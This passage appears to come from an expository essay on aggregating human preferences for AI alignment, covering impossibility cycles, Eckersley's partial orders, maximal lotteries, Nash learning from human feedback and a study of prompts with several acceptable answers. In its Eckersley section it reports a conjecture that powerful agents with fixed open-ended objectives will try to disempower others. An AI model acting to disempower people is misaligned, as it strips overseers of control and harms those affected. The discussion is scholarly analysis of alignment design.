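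- Some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low welfare.

We start with the very happy population in the last principle, make its members slightly happier, and add a great many people whose lives are barely worth living. We then equalise welfare at a very low level, and finally raise everyone's welfare a little while keeping it very low. The first three principles imply that the resulting population is better than the original, which contradicts the fourth.

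Eckersley considers two ways to represent this conflict. One is a *partial order*, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. It must leave at least two of the pairs in the cycle unranked. If it left only one unranked, the other comparisons would imply a ranking for that pair by transitivity, in the wrong direction.

The other is to assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one comparison in the cycle, so the probabilities of violating each comparison must add up to at least 1. In a cycle of n comparisons, at least one is therefore violated with probability 1/n or more, which is at least 25% for the four principles. The three residents whose rankings of the lake, cliffs and field produced a cycle reach this minimum exactly, because a resident drawn at random disagrees with each majority preference one third of the time.

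Eckersley argues that learning values from people does not avoid the problem, because people's choices contain the same conflicts. A learner that outputs a complete ranking has to violate some of the principles. He suggests that an uncertain system could ask for supervision, look for a clearly better option, or choose at random among options that are likely enough to be best.

He also conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. He does not prove either conjecture in the paper. Uncertainty makes a difference only if the system's decision rule responds to it, for example by having the system ask before it acts. A system that maximised the average of its possible objectives would again have a single objective.

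Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, agree that one number may fail to capture even one person's values, and suggest alternatives such as utilities with several dimensions or a range of values. They go further than Eckersley by rejecting combined preferences as the target. In their view, an AI system should follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and the people affected should negotiate these standards. This avoids adding up everyone's utilities, but the negotiators will still need a way to settle disagreements.

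Other researchers keep the preferences but drop the single score. A *maximal lottery* is a random choice among answers that does at least as well as any other in a head-to-head vote. If the lake, cliffs and field form a cycle with equal majorities, each gets a one-third chance. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a chatbot towards such a lottery and achieves the ratio of about η/2, which no method can beat. However, a maximal lottery does not always share influence. Among the 100 residents, a majority prefers the lake to each alternative, so the lottery always picks the lake and the other forty residents never get their way.

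Developers can also train several reward models whose combined choices reproduce the observed split. The chatbot could then offer several answers or let users choose a model. This preserves the fact that people disagree, but not why. In the medicine example, one model would favour treatment and another rest, whether people disagreed about the cure rate or about the harm. Offering both answers makes sense for Priya and Quentin, but Nadia and Oscar would learn more from the trial.

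In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked how often a prompt has more than one acceptable answer. For each of 107 prompts, three of the 20 Malaysian participants judged three answers. For example, a reasonable answer to when Malaysia became independent could be 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers each had the support of at least two judges.

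That figure does not show that the acceptable answers reflect distinct cultural views, although some of the participants' written reasons suggest they do. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The figure does show that picking one winner discards many answers that people would have been happy with.

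### Which theorems apply to learned systems

| Result | Where it applies strictly |
|---|---|
| Borda ranking | Bradley-Terry reward models with unlimited comparisons and a free score for each answer |
| Arrow's theorem | Rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more answers into one ranking |
| Harsanyi's theorem | Systems that follow expected utility and respect unanimity, for people who do the same and share their probabilities |
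| The 1989 theorem on two people | Systems with one probability and one state-independent utility, serving two people who differ in both and rank some pair of outcomes the same way |
| Eckersley's limits | Objectives that face a cycle of ethical principles |

An ordinary reward model does not meet the conditions of the dictatorship theorems, because it scores answers without assigning a separate probability to each state or utility to each outcome. The theorems therefore do not imply that one rater controls a chatbot. They are useful as an analogy, because a reward model also loses the information about which beliefs go with which values. If a reward model reverses a unanimous choice, its developer should first check its features and the comparisons used to train it.

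The 1989 theorem applies directly, not just by analogy, when a system plans ahead. Suppose an agent predicts the results of its actions with its own model of the world, scores those results with a learned utility that does not depend on the state, and maximises the expected score. If it serves two people who differ in both beliefs and tastes, then wherever its forecasts came from, it will reject some act that both prefer unless it has adopted the probability and the utility of the same person.

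The conclusion is less definite for millions of users, because some large populations allow a compromise. But pairwise labels do not contain the information a developer would need to find one.
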